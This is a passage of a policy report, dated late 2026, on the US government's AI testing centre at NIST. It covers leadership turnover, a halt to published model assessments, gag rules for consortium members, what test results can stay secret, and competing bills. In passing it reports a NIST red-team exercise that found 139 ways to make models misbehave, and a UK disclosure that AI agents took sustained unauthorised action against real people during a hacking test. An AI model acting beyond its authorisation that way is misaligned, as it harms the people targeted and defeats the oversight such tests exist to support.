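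Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that public reports indicated the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns. The evidence that Fall was ousted is much weaker than the evidence that Burns was. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

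On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. The force reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names four leaders, none from the Commerce Department: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office.

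Eight days later The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gave a milder version, citing two former government officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. As of 5 December, the White House does not appear to have announced either arrangement, and the centre formally remains part of NIST.

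### When publication stopped

The Associated Press also wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. The centre published its practices for control incidents in October, and on 24 November it released draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps a person do something. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February.

The centre released two model assessments after the reported halt in June. It finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. It then published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. The Kimi K3 assessment appears to be the last. In late November, NIST was still showing the GLM-5.2 assessment under "News and Updates" on the centre's page, so visitors could easily have thought that it was the last.

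Accounts differ partly because people have complained about different gaps:

| What the centre no longer publishes | Last example | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports on named American models | o1, December 2024 | Ended about 18 months before the June halt |
| Results on political censorship in Chinese models | Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Already missing from the DeepSeek V4 Pro report of 1 May 2026 |
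| New assessments of any particular model | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Continued for about six weeks after the halt |

Khanna's letter, dated 13 August, is mainly about censorship. Khanna pointed out that the administration, in its own action plan, had told the centre to publish such evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", and asked whether the centre would test for propaganda in future. The centre left these results out of a report in May, so the June halt cannot explain the omission. Khanna also asked why officials had blocked the centre's assessments, and requested answers by 1 September. No reply appears to be public.

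Nobody has explained why the two July reports came out. Budd had written to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", and his letter may have helped. Officials may also have made an exception for Chinese models, since a report showing that they trail American ones helps American companies.

The silence since July suggests that a ban is still in force but does not prove it. By 5 December it had lasted about four and a half months, roughly as long as the gap between the Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro reports. The centre also published four main reports in fiscal 2026, the number NIST plans for each year if Congress gives it no extra money. However, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had finished its framework for testing new models by the beginning of August, which should have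 weakened the reason officials gave for the halt.

NIST had held back results before. In October 2024, researchers at a security conference in Virginia spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. The exercise, part of NIST's ARIA programme, also exposed weaknesses in the agency's own guidance on generative AI. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) says NIST finished the report near the end of Biden's term and had still not released it by August 2025. The article attributes this to possible conflict with the new administration's policies. This second-hand account is better evidence that the report stayed unpublished than of the reason.

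### What consortium members may say

NIST has also limited what its partners can say. In its 2023 notice, it promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Under the amended 2026 agreement, a member may state that it is working with NIST on a new measurement science, that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products through the consortium, and where to find the official notices. In July, NIST told members that any "further public statements should not be made" and that it would take "appropriate action" against those who made them.

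Members may repost news about the work on social media if NIST published it first. To publish something of their own, such as an opinion article, they must send NIST the draft for review and clearance.

Some of this is reasonable, because a company could use its membership to suggest that NIST had approved its chatbot. Research agreements with government agencies often forbid that, and the original agreement may have had a similar clause. A ban on implying endorsement would have dealt with the problem, but the rule NIST chose also covers criticism. If a patients' group helping to develop ARIA's tools concluded that they miss discrimination, it would need permission to tell patients, though it could tell NIST.

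The rule also prevents an organisation that joined to work on safety from publicly describing safety as the consortium's purpose. The one permitted description is that the work will promote "innovative and secure" AI, whereas the 2023 notice used the phrase "safe and trustworthy" AI.

Some of the consortium's work reaches the public. The Vanguard USA reports that members of Task Group 8 commented on the October practices. NIST had listed only six task groups in July, so outsiders have to work out what the consortium is doing from mentions like this one.

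### Influence and independence

People who want the centre closer to the White House can fairly argue that it would have more influence there. No law obliges anyone in the government or at an AI company to listen to the centre. Officials who report to Kratsios and Cairncross have a better chance of getting a result to the president before he decides whether to block a model. The Associated Press notes that working closer to Trump could also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money than its $10 million a year.

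Britain offers some support for this. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of its institute, also advises the prime minister on AI, yet the institute still publishes results that ministers and developers might have preferred to keep private. But Britain has fewer leading AI companies whose sales a bad result could hurt, so its government has less reason to interfere.

Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a matter of national security that needed discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's place on the Super Intelligence Force is slight evidence against Toh's view, because the Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer law, as it did against Rite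 Aid. However, Trump gave the force the job of keeping America ahead in AI, and two of its four leaders come from intelligence and defence.

No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. The known interventions are the removal of a director, the withdrawal of an announcement and the halt to publication. These still give outsiders reason for doubt, because they can't check whether results have been softened if they never see the results.

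The pressure could also go the other way. A White House that removed a director partly because he had worked at Anthropic might welcome a harsh report on Anthropic's next model. Leaving the centre entirely to the Commerce Department would not solve the problem, because Commerce's aim of promoting American AI is also a conflict of interest.

Developers have mostly taken the centre's side. In June OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, praised its tests. OpenAI's support is good evidence that the staff are competent, but the company has an interest in the outcome. OpenAI has worked with the centre for years, and AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might worry about national security officials delaying their releases. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, warned that overzealous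 testing could slow deployment no matter who ran the tests.

### What can reasonably stay secret

The case for secrecy is strongest when a result would itself help an attacker. If a model writes a working attack on a power company's software, publishing the attack would be reckless. Publishing the share of such tasks the model completed is much less dangerous and tells the power company how urgently to improve its defences. Other kinds of result call for different treatment:

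| Result | Main reason to withhold it | What the centre could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks or weapons instructions that a model produced | Someone could use them | The kind of task and the success rate |
| A flaw that lets attackers hijack a product | Attackers could exploit it before the developer fixes it | The hijacking rate soon, and the details after the fix |
| Test questions | Developers could train models on them | Scores, methods and a few sample questions |
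| Mistakes in ordinary work, or unequal treatment of groups | Mostly the developer's embarrassment, once testers remove personal data | Nearly everything |

Keeping test questions private guards against contamination, as Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop about the DualChem chemistry test. This purpose is unrelated to national security and does not justify withholding the scores.

Outside experts may need more than a score, though. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that an agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake in the process, which only a record of its steps would reveal. The centre could publish the whole record of a flight-booking test but show the record of a simulated attack on a company network only to a few cleared researchers.

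Officials can object that even scores are sensitive. A foreign intelligence service could use a table of American models' hacking abilities to choose which model to steal. The Kimi K3 report avoided this problem by giving average results for the best American models without naming them, so defenders could see how far ahead those models were. This is more useful to network defenders than to buyers, who need the names.

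In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models. Its findings and recommendations are public, but it has a classified annex. The report found that the security of these models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A company deciding whether to use one of the models can act on that warning without seeing the intelligence behind it.

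The White House has been more secretive with its framework for testing new models. Under the June order, developers may give the government access up to 30 days before a release. The framework was still confidential in September, and neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or say that a review took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to say that the company had submitted its Astra model. If a developer says nothing, its customers can't tell whether the model did well, did badly or never went through a review. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release at least the framework. Publishing the rules on which models need a review and how it works would give an attacker very little help.

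Secrecy also has drawbacks if the purpose is security or competitiveness. Budd agreed with the administration about protecting infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. But he wanted the centre to publish because its reports had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models, and because open findings help other researchers build better tests. In October, the centre and its partner agencies similarly asked companies to tell the public about control incidents as early as feasible, where appropriate.

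The British AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a testing body can focus on security and still publish a good deal, even with a former intelligence official in charge. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of tests in areas "critical to national security and public safety" to show the public how models were changing.

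Who has the final say seems to matter more. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that the centre had been able to share findings because it was a civilian agency, and that the sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control. The centre's mission still includes "unclassified evaluations". One workable division would leave classified hacking tests to the NSA and let the centre publish the results of the rest.

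### Proposals for a permanent home

The executive branch created the centre and can rename, move or close it without asking Congress. Several proposals would give its work a firmer basis, but each would give that work a different purpose and put it in a different part of government.

| Proposal | Purpose it would fix | Where the work would sit | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Security, both national and economic | NIST, with a study of leaving | Committee approved it on 25 June; no floor vote apparent |
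| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Competitiveness, with security safeguards | NIST | Senators introduced it on 26 February; no floor vote apparent |
| Great American AI Act (House) | Mainly safety, through outside audits of leading models | Commerce Department, outside NIST | Discussion draft; apparently not introduced |
| Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse | Safety and independence from developers | Private auditors under federal oversight | Think-tank proposal |
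| National AI Laboratory | Competitiveness | A contractor-run laboratory for the Commerce Department | Think-tank proposal |

Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest. It would name a Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring "AI" to the title, and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. Congress would have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte withdrew his amendment for $100 million a year. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, supported an increase but did not want the figure to endanger the bill, according to Roll Call.

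The bill also orders a study of whether the centre should move from NIST to another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department. Two people familiar with the committee's talks told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered other departments, because Commerce's main mission of economic growth could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Pentagon has expertise in military uses, and the State Department in diplomacy. A move to the Pentagon would tie the centre to security more firmly than any name, and the public would probably see less of its work.

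The Senate bill's four sponsors, two from each party, put more weight on competitiveness. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said the bill would keep the United States ahead in "AI-driven innovation and competitiveness" for decades. According to MeriTalk, it would order a review of regulations that may hinder innovation and require federal science agencies to release at least 20 datasets for AI development. It would also keep China out of international standards coalitions unless China met certain trade conditions. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that NIST, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation would run shared facilities for testing what AI systems can and cannot do. The bill's supporters include a software industry association and groups concerned with AI risks, which suggests that a competitiveness bill can attract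 people who care most about safety.

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would change the centre's job the most. It would authorise $100 million and have the centre license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Leading developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and Transformer reported that this had left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

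Private auditors already matter, because leading AI companies promised in their autumn 2026 agreement with Trump to work with "independent auditors". A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too much. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a way round this:

1. The clearinghouse sets minimum standards and accredits auditors that meet them.
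2. Developers that opt in pay fees to fund the system.
3. The clearinghouse, not the developer, assigns an auditor to each audit.

The second step is the weak point because a developer that expects a bad audit can decline to participate. Congress could make participation mandatory, or government buyers could require it of their suppliers.

The clearinghouse proposal rests partly on doubts about whether any federal agency can stay independent. It cites two Supreme Court decisions: *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, on the president's power to remove the heads of independent commissions. If those doubts are justified, the bills could protect the centre's duties but might not protect its next director from being dismissed after four days. The bills would also need to require publication, because a centre with a secure budget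 can still be ordered to withhold its results.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department pay an outside organisation to run a research laboratory, much as NASA pays Caltech to run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The department would set the goals, and the laboratory would choose its methods. The laboratory could pay more than the civil service, whose salary cap is about half of what many new PhDs earn at AI companies, and would offer researchers the freedom to publish. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and similar laboratories have recently taken about 18 months to set up. The proposal presents the laboratory as a way to increase exports and lead on standards, although much of the testing it describes would also suit a safety or security programme. Because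 the department would still fund the laboratory, the contract would need to guarantee its freedom to publish.

Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities, which may be less willing to override state laws.
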